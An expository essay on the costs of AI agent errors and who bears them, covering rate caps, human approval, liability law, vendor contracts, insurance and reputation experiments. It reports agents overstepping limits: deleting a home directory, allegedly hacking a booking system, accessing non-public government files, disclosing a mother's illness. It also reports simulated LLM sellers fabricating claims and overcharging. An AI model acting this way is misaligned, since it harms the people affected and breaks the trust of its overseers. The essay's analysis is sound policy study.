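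Unlike a preview, a test of a destructive command can do real damage. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports on Sebastien Guillemot, who had Claude write a script to clean up temporary files. The agent tested whether the script would recognise his home directory as dangerous to delete. The script did, but the test's own cleanup step reused the same variable and deleted the directory. Guillemot recovered most of his data from Git, session logs and other sources. He would have lost nothing if the agent had run the test on a disposable copy.

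Capping how many actions an agent can take per hour limits the damage from errors nobody has noticed. The most damage an agent can do is its number of actions per hour, multiplied by the hours until someone notices and the harm from each error. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes a large US retailer where an employee used AI to automate customer emails. Because of a mistake in the instructions, the system sent false refund and cancellation notices to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. A cap of 100 emails an hour would have kept the number to about 600. Holding the first 20 for a staff member to read might have stopped nearly all of them. The account comes from an executive at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, and it doesn't name the retailer, so the details are hard to check.

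The same executive described an electronics company whose flagship device appeared at an 85 percent discount for three hours, during which more than 700 customers ordered it. The company could have prevented this with a cap on amounts, such as requiring approval for any price cut of more than 30 percent.

Caps have to limit the total as well as each action. If the shop's agent may refund up to 100 dollars at a time, it could still refund 90 dollars three times for one order, so the total refunded per order and per day should also be capped. Caps also slow legitimate work. At 100 emails an hour, a planned mailing to 18,000 customers would take more than a week, so a person needs to be able to raise the limit.

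A new model may also behave very differently from the one it replaces. In a simulation by Vals AI, covered in TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund*, six assistants were told to try everything to get a refund after the deadline. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, while Claude Opus 5.5 sent eight in twelve weeks. Each model ran only once, so the counts are a poor guide to its usual behaviour, but a shop that sets a message cap in its software doesn't have to predict that behaviour. A cap would not have stopped the most serious lapse, in which Claude Fable 5.1 told five organisations about the illness of the passenger's mother, because almost any limit would allow five messages.

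### What human approval can catch

Human approval is for actions that remain irreversible despite these measures, such as erasing an account before the 30 days are up. A reviewer can catch only the errors she can see from the request. If the screen shows only "Delete account 48213?", she can do little but agree. If it also shows that the request came from an email address added yesterday, she may suspect a thief. She won't catch an error if she and the agent both got it from the same help page.

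Approval becomes less useful when requests are frequent and nearly all of them are fine, because the reviewer's attention can slip. Suppose the shop's agent proposes 20 immediate deletions a day and 1 in 100 is wrong, so the reviewer sees one bad request every five working days on average. Without review, the expected loss is 20 dollars per request. A one-minute review costs 1 dollar and saves an expected 16 dollars if she catches 80 percent of the errors. If she catches only 20 percent, it saves 4 dollars, which is still more than the review costs.

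If 5 percent of refund decisions are wrong and each error costs 50 dollars, an attentive reviewer saves 2 dollars per request. An inattentive one saves 50 cents, which is less than her time costs. Reviewing refunds would also use up attention that she needs for deletions, so the shop should not ask for approval of routine refunds.

Waghmare and Sufi counted how often their gate would prompt people, but not how well people would respond. People can respond wrongly, as happened in their own review of the labels. The reviewer approved 139 of the AI system's suggested ratings in batches, and at least one was wrong because it classed a tool that could write to a file as having no effect. We can't tell from one reviewer on one project how common such mistakes are.

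People also switch approval off. According to *Empty Pockets*, The Daily WTF's commentary on the PocketOS accident, Cursor requires approval for every action by an outside tool until the user adds the tool to an allow-list. A deployer can make this less tempting by requiring approval only when it matters. The database company Prisma does so in its guidance for coding agents, *agents md for databases*, which requires explicit human confirmation before an agent deletes data but exempts throwaway databases created for the task. Prisma's software also enforces a version of the rule, so compliance doesn't depend entirely on the agent.

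The shop can measure how often its reviewers miss wrong deletion requests by mixing in fake ones that are clearly wrong and that the software will never carry out. If staff approve 9 of 30, they miss about 30 percent, though with so few tests the true figure could be from about 17 to 48 percent. The shop can use the measured rate in the calculation above instead of assuming 80 percent.

### What developers ask of their models

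Developers also publish rules for how their models should handle consequential actions. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a public description of the behaviour it aims for. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) listed mistakes in carrying out a task, such as giving a wrong medication dose, as a distinct risk, and said that models could reduce the harm by controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI added that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling what they change in the real world.

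The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, because they are taking more consequential actions. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI gives clearer guidance in the new version on authorisation and on tradeoffs between goals, and asks models to support human oversight and correction.

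It also moves the instruction to control and communicate side effects from root level to user level, according to the list of changes cited in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). Developers and users can now adjust this rule, which they could not override at root level. The shop has more freedom as a result, but also more responsibility, because it has to state in its own instructions which actions need confirmation.

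The document describes a goal that OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which teach a model little about difficult cases. CNA compares the Model Spec to Anthropic's constitution, the written principles that guide Claude's behaviour. Such principles work only if the model follows them. OpenAI's separate confirmation policy, described earlier, made unauthorised transactions rarer but did not eliminate them. The shop should therefore build the confirmation for deletions into the software that carries them out.

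### Verifying the result and repairing errors

After each action, software should read the affected records instead of relying on the agent's report. For a 40-dollar refund, it should check that the right customer received the money only once and that nothing else in the account changed. The second check matters because agents often complete a task while damaging something else, as *VeriHarm-Bench* found.

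If the check fails, the shop should first take away the agent's ability to change anything. Abdelwahab observes that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake, and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix it.

Next, staff need to find everyone affected. In the earlier example, an outdated help page led the agent to tell 2,000 customers that they had 14 days, not 30, to return electronics. If the shop logs which pages the agent read for each answer, staff can list all 2,000 from a single complaint. If it logs only the conversations, they have to search for "14 days" and will miss every customer who was told "two weeks".

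Staff then reverse what they can. Zhai and colleagues propose going back to the earliest action that conflicts with what the user now wants, undoing or compensating for everything from there on, and keeping the work before it. In tests with simulated tools, this gave results about as good as starting again while discarding roughly a fifteenth as many steps. The tests involved users who changed their minds, but the rule should also suit errors if staff can identify the first wrong step. For the wrong return period, the shop can reopen the return window for anyone who missed it, and it has no records to restore.

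The shop also has to tell the customers about the error soon. If the 30 days run out for 100 customers each day, and each loses 20 dollars, every day of delay adds 2,000 dollars to the damage. The message should explain what was wrong, what the shop has already fixed, and what the customer still has to do. The Uber study suggests adding a coupon, since an apology alone did little.

OpenAI was slow to disclose a more serious incident. In June 2026, one of its agents gained access to non-public files in an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI didn't notify the agency until 10 September, although it had discovered the access weeks earlier. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* gives both July and mid-August as the discovery date. OpenAI later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A shop also shouldn't wait for a complete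 investigation before notifying customers if they could limit their own losses in the meantime.

Finally, the shop corrects its cost table, which assumed that one wrongly suspended customer in a hundred would miss the 30-day deadline. Suppose that after a year it finds 50 wrong suspensions and that 3 of those customers lost their data. At 6 percent, missed deadlines add 120 dollars to the average cost of an error instead of 20, which raises that cost from 40 to 140 dollars and the threshold from 0.875 to about 0.964. The agent should now escalate requests at 95 percent confidence, which it used to handle itself. Three cases are weak evidence. The true share could be from about 2 to 16 percent, or higher, because some customers who lost their data may never have complained. The shop could also send a reminder to a second address a week before it erases anything. If that reduced the share to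 1 percent, the threshold would return to 0.875.

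## Making developers and deployers bear the cost of errors

The thresholds in the earlier sections are based on the whole loss from an error, whoever bears it. A shop that counted only its own losses would set them lower. Suppose a wrong refund decision costs 50 dollars in total, but the shop bears only 10 dollars of that because most wronged customers neither complain nor leave. An escalation still costs the shop 5 dollars, so its own best threshold is 1 − 5/10 = 0.50 rather than 1 − 5/50 = 0.90.

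If the agent is 70 percent confident about a refund request and decides it, the expected loss is 15 dollars, of which the shop bears 3 and its customers 12. Escalating the request would cost the shop 5 dollars, so the shop saves 2 dollars by letting the agent decide. If the shop's share of each error were 5 dollars or less, it would never escalate a refund.

The gap is smaller for deletions. The shop bears 1,300 of the 2,000 dollars, which lowers its threshold only from 0.9975 to 0.9962. The incentive is weakest for moderate losses that customers bear without complaining.

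### How liability closes the gap, and where it fails

If the law makes the shop pay its customers the other 40 dollars, an error costs the shop the full 50 dollars and its best threshold rises to 0.90. This works even if regulators don't know what a threshold is. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a financial incentive to find and test for risks before release.

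This works only if customers claim. If one in four does, the shop expects to pay 10 dollars per error on top of its own 10-dollar loss, and its threshold falls to 0.75. A court would have to award each claimant 160 dollars, four times her loss, to bring the threshold back to 0.90, but ordinary damages cover only the loss.

Some people never find out they have a claim. Axios reports that an Australian asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The person who lost the place could easily have blamed a glitch. Others know they have a claim but won't spend a day on paperwork to recover 40 dollars, so these claims go unpursued unless a regulator or a class action takes up many of them together.

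A company can also be too poor to pay for an error. In the earlier example, one wrong deletion in 10,000 costs 10 million dollars, which adds 1,000 dollars to the average cost of a wrong deletion. A shop with 200,000 dollars in assets can't lose more than that, so the same risk adds only 20 dollars to the shop's average cost.

Liability can also be too high. If the shop had to pay 500 dollars for every wrong refund decision, its threshold would be about 0.99. The agent would hand over a request even when it was 97 percent confident, spending 5 dollars to avoid an expected loss of 1.50. The problem would be worse if the shop could turn customers away without paying anything. H would then be 0 and the threshold 1, so the agent should refuse every request it isn't certain about. The law therefore has to treat a wrongful refusal as an error too.

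Lawyers disagree about whether a company should pay for all the harm its agent causes (strict liability) or only if it failed to take reasonable care (negligence). Under strict liability, the shop chooses its own threshold. Under negligence, a court decides what care was reasonable, and customers bear the remaining losses if the shop meets that standard. If courts treated 0.90 as reasonable, the shop would have good reason to reach it but little reason to make its agent more accurate.

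Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they consider AI socially useful. Without strict liability, plaintiffs would have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the norms for these are still emerging. Anat Lior of Drexel University replies that a court can sometimes infer fault from the event alone, as when an autonomous car runs a red light. Fault is harder to infer from a wrong refund, because even a carefully built agent gets some refunds wrong.

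Strict liability gives companies a reason to test their agents wherever testing reduces errors, because fewer errors mean less compensation. At 40 dollars per error, a company pays 80 dollars if its agent gets 2 decisions in 100 wrong, and 400 dollars if it gets 10 wrong. *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a Business Times opinion piece by a senior official at Singapore's government technology agency, objects that strict liability removes the incentive to test, since careful and careless companies face the same payout. The payout is the same for each accident, but the careful company has fewer accidents.

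### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a dispute over a few hundred Canadian dollars. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline gave no such discount after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare within a week of the first booking. According to the ruling, an airline representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides couldn't agree on a refund.

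Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page, and it relied on contract terms that it never produced. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the first argument in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", and called it "a remarkable submission". The Business Times attributes the phrase "a separate legal entity" to the airline, but it is Rivers's summary.

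Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation and found that Moffatt had proved all five elements: the airline owed him a duty of care, its statement was misleading, it made the statement carelessly, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and his reliance caused a loss. Rivers reasoned that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it appears on a fixed page or comes from a chatbot. He also found that the airline hadn't explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the site against another.

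The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars: 650.88 in damages, 36.14 in interest and 125 in tribunal fees. The damages seem to be 10 dollars too low, because the two tickets add up to 1,640.36 dollars, not the 1,630.36 given in the decision.

The award was a weak deterrent. Giving Moffatt the discount would have cost the airline about $651, and refusing it cost $812 plus staff time. Leaving aside staff time and bad publicity, if fewer than four in five misled passengers went to the tribunal, refusing them all the discount would have cost less than giving it to them all. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, waited 15 months for the decision.

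The ruling's legal authority is also limited. The tribunal handles small claims in one Canadian province, and Business Law Today notes that its ruling is not a court decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to other legal scholars, Steve Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers never had to decide how much testing would have been enough. The ruling therefore offers little guidance on whether a shop with a measured error rate and a sensible threshold would succeed in arguing that it had taken reasonable care.

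### A false policy that nobody had to sue over

Cursor lost money without being sued when its support bot gave customers a false login policy. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the bot said each subscription was limited to one device, and co-founder Michael Truell had to explain on Reddit that customers could use several.

The bot's error inconvenienced customers who believed it, but hardly enough to justify a lawsuit. Cursor mainly suffered damage to its reputation, including subscriptions that users reported cancelling. This penalty requires no proof of negligence, but it works only if customers can leave and other people hear about the error. Cursor's customers are programmers who read the same forums. Word is much less likely to spread about a shop that wrongly refuses one refund at a time.

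### The law in December 2026

In several places, a deployer can't escape liability by blaming its agent. Under the UK government's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a business is as responsible for its AI agent as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) reports that a California statute bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. These rules determine who must answer a claim, but the customer may still have to prove negligence and loss.

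A developer can be harder to hold liable, especially if nobody believed the false statement. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement, but the journalist didn't believe it. A Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users about mistakes and Walters hadn't shown any harm. Moffatt, by contrast, had lost money by relying on a company's statement about its own fares.

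US courts may also treat an AI system as a product. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward. The court did not decide whether the company was liable.

The EU has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects, even without proof of carelessness. A court can presume a defect if the technology's complexity makes one excessively difficult for the claimant to prove.

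The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses such as those from a wrong refund decision. A private customer whose data the agent erased might have a claim, probably against whoever made the agent. The bookkeeper would not, because she used her data for work. A single error is also not necessarily a defect, because a product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

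The US has no federal statute on liability for AI agents. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which concerns hacking. Dickinson Wright still described it as a proposal on 9 November. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of the federal computer crime law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build reasonable safeguards. The existing law generally requires intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

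The bill would not cover ordinary errors by the shop's agent, such as issuing a wrong refund or deleting the wrong account with a tool the shop gave it, because these don't involve hacking. The PocketOS deletion comes closer to being covered because the agent used an access token it had found, but a prosecutor would still have to prove recklessness or missing safeguards.

Hawley had described a broader idea the day before, as reported in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Companies would be liable for agents they had designed recklessly, for example if one crashed a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank. Even this broader rule would not cover a carefully designed agent that is wrong one time in ten.

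Another Senate bill, the *AI LEAD Act*, is more relevant to honest errors. The Senate Judiciary Committee's text has separate sections on developers' and deployers' liability for harm to businesses or consumers, and a third on unconscionable limits on liability. The third section matters because contracts now put most of the loss on the deployer.

### How contracts move the loss

Suppose the shop compensates one of its customers for a wrong deletion and then asks the model's developer to reimburse it. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the shop would probably get little or nothing. The shop has to judge whether outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them. Anthropic does not promise that outputs are accurate. It excludes liability for lost data, profits and goodwill, and limits its other liability to the fees the shop paid in the previous 12 months. It defends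 the shop against third-party claims only if those claims concern intellectual property.

If the shop pays 500 dollars a month for the model, it can recover at most 6,000 dollars. Twenty wrong deletions would cost the shop itself 26,000 dollars, and much of that might fall under the exclusions.

Similarly, the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement made the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for checking their accuracy. It also required the customer to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sued over an application the customer had built. If someone whose account the agent had deleted sued OpenAI instead of the shop, the shop could have to pay those costs too.

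OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for the actions an agent takes on their behalf, including purchases, and for "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". The shop's cost table is meant for roughly this kind of oversight, but the terms leave users to work out what oversight is appropriate.

Meta's new terms took effect on 30 October. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* reports that they make business customers entirely responsible for AI errors, and that businesses accept the terms by continuing to use Meta's products. According to Reworked, every major provider of AI to businesses disclaims the accuracy of its outputs and typically caps damages at 12 months' fees. Large buyers may get better terms. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) says the customer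 bears the risk of errors such as a wrong payment to a supplier, but that AI suppliers sometimes negotiate.

There is a reasonable case for putting the loss on the deployer. The developer doesn't know that a customer keeps three years of invoices in her account, and it can't add a 30-day suspension to the shop's software. If the developer had to pay for wrong deletions, even an error rate of one in 400 would add 5 dollars to the cost of each deletion request. A developer that couldn't tell deletion requests from film trivia questions would have to spread that cost over all its customers.

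But the shop can't retrain the model or remove overconfidence introduced by an update. Suppose one such fault costs 10,000 deployers 1,000 dollars each per year. A developer that bears none of that 10 million dollars has little direct reason to spend even 1 million on fixing the fault. It may lose business to a better competitor, but only if customers can measure the difference. Lior told Axios that the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with hosts and deployers sharing it when their choices contributed to the harm. That seems a better division than the standard terms, although courts would have to work out which choices caused which errors.

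The Business Times points out that contracts bind only the companies that signed them, so a third party whose data leaks can still sue. In the UK, a disclaimer between businesses has to pass a legal test of reasonableness, and EM Law (2026) advises that it must be highly specific to do so. Passing the disclaimer on to customers may not work either. Anthropic requires the shop to tell its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them, but Rivers saw no reason why Air Canada's customers should have to double-check its chatbot. The shop could therefore owe its customers the full loss and be unable to recover any of it from the developer.

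### Insurance and performance guarantees

Insurance can cover a loss that would bankrupt the shop, but it can also weaken the incentive that liability created. If the shop must pay 40 dollars to every wronged customer, its threshold is 0.90. If an insurer pays those 40 dollars for a fixed premium, each error again costs the shop only 10 dollars, and its threshold drops back to 0.50.

The insurer can prevent this by making the premium depend on the error rate. Suppose the agent decides 10,000 refund requests a year and every wronged customer claims 40 dollars. At an error rate of 5 percent, the insurer expects to pay 20,000 dollars in claims and charges 26,000, which includes 30 percent for its own costs and profit. At 2 percent, the premium is 10,400 dollars. The shop saves 15,600 dollars a year by lowering its error rate from 5 to 2 percent, so it should pay for any improvement that achieves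 this for less.

A deductible, the part of each claim that the shop pays itself, has a similar effect and doesn't require anyone to measure the error rate. With a deductible of 20 dollars per error, the shop bears 30 dollars in total and its threshold is about 0.83. The shop should probably pay for individual refund errors itself and insure only against large losses, such as the outdated help page that cost 40,000 dollars.

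PYMNTS reports that Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, launched insurance of this kind in May 2025 through a startup called Armilla. It pays for court claims against a business when an underperforming AI product has harmed a customer or third party. On that description, it wouldn't cover revenue lost when users cancel subscriptions, as Cursor's users reported doing, or help customers who never sue. Ordinary business policies may not cover what this insurance leaves out, since the Tom's Hardware article cited earlier reported that major insurers were moving to avoid liability for AI lawsuits.

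Insurers have few past losses on which to base premiums. Suppose an insurer covers 500 shops for two years and sees no catastrophic failure. By the rule given earlier for error-free cases, that record is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 failures per 1,000 shops a year. If a failure costs 1 million dollars, the right premium could be anywhere from almost nothing to 3,000 dollars per shop. More years of data may not narrow this range as they would for house fires, because the shops may change models several times in the meantime. If all 500 use the same model, they may also fail together, so the insurer has learned less than it would from 1,000 independent shop-years.

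An insurer could instead base the premium on tests of the agent, using the shop's own cases and error costs. The insurer would have to choose the cases itself, because the shop could otherwise submit easy ones. It would also have to repeat the tests every time the model changed.

A performance guarantee makes the company that sells an agent bear part of the loss from its errors. Suppose the seller promises a shop that at most 2 percent of refund decisions will be wrong and agrees to pay 50 dollars for each error above that. If 300 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, the seller owes the shop 5,000 dollars for the extra 100. This gives the seller a reason to fix faults that the shop can't fix, although it gains nothing under the guarantee by reducing errors below 2 percent.

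The guarantee also has to set a minimum share of requests that the agent decides itself, such as 70 percent. Otherwise the seller could meet the target by making the agent escalate almost everything, which would cost the shop 5 dollars per escalation. The two companies would also need to agree on who decides whether a refund was wrong and what happens if the shop changes its returns policy or a wave of fraud makes the requests harder.

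### Who answers for the error inside the company

Even when the law, a contract or an insurer makes the company pay, someone inside it still has to respond. In 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School asked more than 1,000 business leaders who is responsible when an AI system makes a consequential error. According to Entrepreneur, about a quarter each chose the employee using the system, that employee's manager and the company's risk team. Around 10 percent chose the vendor, and about as many were unsure.

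The survey measured opinions, not what companies do after an accident. Still, if managers disagree this much, a company could easily pay for an error without anyone changing the agent. In the shop, the support manager might set the refund threshold and pay for escalations from her budget, while the legal department pays the claims. An escalation costs her 5 dollars and an error costs her nothing, so she saves money by never escalating, even if the shop pays the full 50 dollars for an error. The shop can correct this by charging errors to the same budget as escalations.

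## Using reputation to discipline agents

An error can cost a company money even if no court, contract or insurer makes it pay, because customers who notice the error may leave, as some of Cursor's users said they did. How careful this threat makes the company depends on how many errors customers notice and how much future profit it loses when they leave.

### When checking pays

Suppose a company sells answers through an agent and can check each answer before sending it. A check costs k and lowers the probability of an error by d. Customers notice a share q of the errors, and a customer who notices one never comes back. The company would have earned V from her in the future, and it values a future dollar at δ dollars today. Checking pays when

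q × δ × d × V ≥ k

Suppose δ is 0.95, V is 20 dollars and k is 50 cents, and a check lowers the chance of an error from 6 to 2 percent, so d is 0.04. If customers notice every error, each check protects 76 cents of future profit, more than it costs. If they notice half, it protects only 38 cents, and the company does better by not checking. Checking breaks even when customers notice about two-thirds of errors.

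### A market in which sellers check

Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, build a similar condition into a model of a whole market. Companies buy answers from language models and resell them. Each company picks a language model with a given fee per question and basic error rate h, and posts a fixed price. In every period it decides how much effort e to put into checking, and customers can't see that effort. Checking reduces the error rate to h × exp(−βe), where β measures how well checking works, and each extra unit of effort costs more than the last.

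Some customers gain more from a correct answer and lose more from a wrong one than others, but everyone gets the same contract. A customer who receives a wrong answer always notices and leaves for good. New customers, who know nothing about past errors, replace those who leave, so the only punishment for an error is losing that customer.

A company will check only if the cost of checking is at most δ times the fall in the error rate times V, the profit it still expects from the customer. This is the condition above with q equal to 1, except that V now depends on the price. If competition pushed the price down to cost, V would be zero and nobody would check. The price therefore has to include a markup, and competition lowers the price only to the point where checking is still just worthwhile. If companies put no value on the future (δ = 0), they don't check and compete only on price and choice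 of model.

In equilibrium, companies offer the contract that is worth most to the average customer over time. When more customers lose heavily from errors, the average customer gains more from extra checking, even at a higher price. The higher price also gives the company more to lose. Iyidogan and Ozkes conclude that customers in fields such as law and medicine will get more thorough checking and pay more for it.

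In the paper's numerical example, a less demanding customer gains 1 from a correct answer and loses 1.5 from a wrong one, while a demanding customer gains 3 and loses 10. The cheaper of two models costs 0.05 per question and is wrong 20 percent of the time. As the share of demanding customers grows, effort rises and then levels off at about 1.97. At that level, the formulas give an error rate of about 5 percent for the cheaper model and a price of about 0.87, of which 0.05 covers the model, 0.49 covers checking, and 0.33 is markup that gives the company something to lose. Less demanding customers gain almost nothing at that price, so effort probably stops rising because any more would drive them away. Once demanding customers make up about a quarter of the market, a more accurate model with a higher fee becomes the better choice.

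The paper is purely theoretical and assumes that customers notice every error. This assumption matters most in fields where it is least plausible, such as law and medicine. A client may not learn that a contract clause was wrong until a dispute years later, and a patient may never connect a bad outcome with bad advice. These fields could have many demanding customers and still get little checking, because q, the chance that a customer notices an error, is low.

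### A platform that sees only complaints

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) tests reputation in a simulated online marketplace where the platform can't tell which claims are false. Thirty merchants, each run by a language model, write product listings based on real catalogues. Each merchant sees its rivals' listings and some of a product's true features, and can add other features to its listing. An addition counts as fabricated if the full product record doesn't support it. This is closer to deception than to honest error, but the platform has the same problem with both, because it sees only complaints, some of which satisfied buyers file by mistake.

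The platform lowers a merchant's rating in proportion to its complaint rate above a tolerance of about 7.5 percent. If 15 percent of buyers complain, only the excess 7.5 points count. The penalty is up to 4.6 times as heavy for a top-rated merchant as for a bottom-rated one, because buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so each false claim produces fewer complaints. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91 percent under a flat penalty with no tolerance.

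The penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote. Fabrication fell only when the software also added a note after a merchant's rating dropped, with instructions to watch its rating and sales and reconsider whatever might have lowered them. When the note stayed in the merchant's context for the remaining rounds, the fabricated share of additions fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. When the note appeared only in the round after a drop, merchants resumed fabricating as soon as their ratings recovered.

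Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, because a neutral note shown at the same moments had no effect. But when they showed the reputation note in every round, merchants also became more honest in markets where lying carried no penalty. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from the note's wording, with the penalty determining when it appears. This fits the weak response to stated penalties in the earlier experiments. A shop can't assume that an agent will connect falling sales with its own mistakes unless someone points out the connection.

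Ratings also protected buyers whether or not merchants improved, because low-rated merchants sold less. Similarly, an agent that never improves does less damage if fewer people use it.

The researchers also told merchants to fabricate just enough to stay within the tolerance. The models fabricated too much, and their ratings collapsed. A merchant that calculated perfectly could avoid the penalty and still do some harm, which the researchers put at 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. If mistaken complaints became four times as common, the platform would have to tolerate more of them, and the harm would rise to 0.125. These results all come from simulated buyers, at most six rounds, and four older models, including GPT-4.1-mini.

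### Buyers who cannot judge quality

Some buyers can't tell good work from bad even after it is done. A driver whose car starts again doesn't know whether it needed the expensive repair. Erlei and Meub (2026) recreated this situation in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both the buyers and the sellers. In each market, four sellers competed for four buyers over 16 rounds. Each buyer had either a small or a serious problem, with equal probability, and only the seller knew which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both kinds. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer, and staying out of the market was worth 1.6.

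In half the markets, sellers kept the same name throughout, so buyers could remember who had failed them. In the other half, the names changed every round. Erlei and Meub also varied the sellers' instructions. Some sellers had no stated goal, and others were told to maximise their own profit, care only about fairness towards the buyer, or maximise the joint profit of buyer and seller. The table shows how often sellers gave the cheap treatment for a serious problem. The first row comes from an earlier experiment with people.

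| Sellers | Names changed | Names stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 99.8% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1, own profit | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.1, joint profit | 6.4% | 3.4% |

Lasting names made little difference compared with the instructions. When sellers had no stated goal, lasting names raised the four buyers' combined income over the 16 rounds from 103 to 184. When sellers maximised their own profit, lasting names lowered it from 160 to 55, which is less than the roughly 102 buyers could have had by staying out of the market. For sellers with no stated goal, overcharging rose with lasting names on one of the paper's two measures and fell on the other.

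The likely reason is that the buyers chose mainly by price. They could see that a treatment had failed, yet they kept going back to cheap sellers, so cheating put little of a seller's future profit at risk. The shop's human customers may be less forgiving. But if they start shopping through agents that choose mainly by price, reputation will discipline the shop less than it does now.

People cheated somewhat less under lasting names even though the game had a known last round, which in theory removes any effect of reputation on purely selfish players. Such players have no reason to be honest in round 16, so they have none in round 15 either, and so on back to the start.

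### An agent that can shed its record

In both experiments, a merchant or seller with a bad record could not start again. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that real agents can, and that reputation is therefore the wrong tool for governing them. An agent consists of a model, instructions, tools and a memory, and its operator can replace any of these without changing the name its ratings are attached to. The ratings may then no longer reflect how the agent behaves.

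A reputation can be separated from the agent that earned it in at least three ways. An operator can keep a well-rated name and swap the model behind it, or drop a badly rated name and relaunch the same agent under a new one. Someone can also copy a trusted agent, alter the copy and benefit from its resemblance to the original. Separately, an agent can build a good record within hours by completing thousands of trivial jobs, then exploit that record on one valuable job.

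The swap can happen without bad intentions. If the shop's agent has earned 4.8 stars and the shop switches it to a cheaper model, customers will still see 4.8 stars, although nobody has rated the new agent.

Hu and colleagues add that punishment doesn't teach an agent anything. Its model stays fixed while in use, and a lesson stored in its memory disappears if the operator clears it. This objection seems to weaken the case for reputation less than the problem of names does. In Iyidogan and Ozkes's model, the company decides how much to check, and it can respond to lost profits even if its agent can't. A fixed model can also make past results more informative. If nothing about an agent or its cases has changed, its error rate next month should be close to last month's. However, Hu and colleagues cite evidence that behaviour can drift even without deliberate changes.

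A good reputation can make cheating more tempting. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that handles customers' money for a fee and can at any time take part of that money and start again with a poor record. A better reputation brings in more money, which increases both the fees the agent would lose by cheating and the amount it could take.

Suppose the fee is 6 cents per dollar handled and the agent could take 70 cents of each dollar. If a dollar in the next period is worth 95 cents today, an endless stream of 6-cent fees is worth 0.06/(1 − 0.95) = $1.20. That is more than the 70 cents the agent could take, so a better reputation gives it more reason to be honest. If a dollar in the next period is worth only 90 cents today, the fees are worth 60 cents, which is less than the agent could take, so each improvement in reputation makes cheating more attractive.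 This comparison holds when reputation changes slowly.

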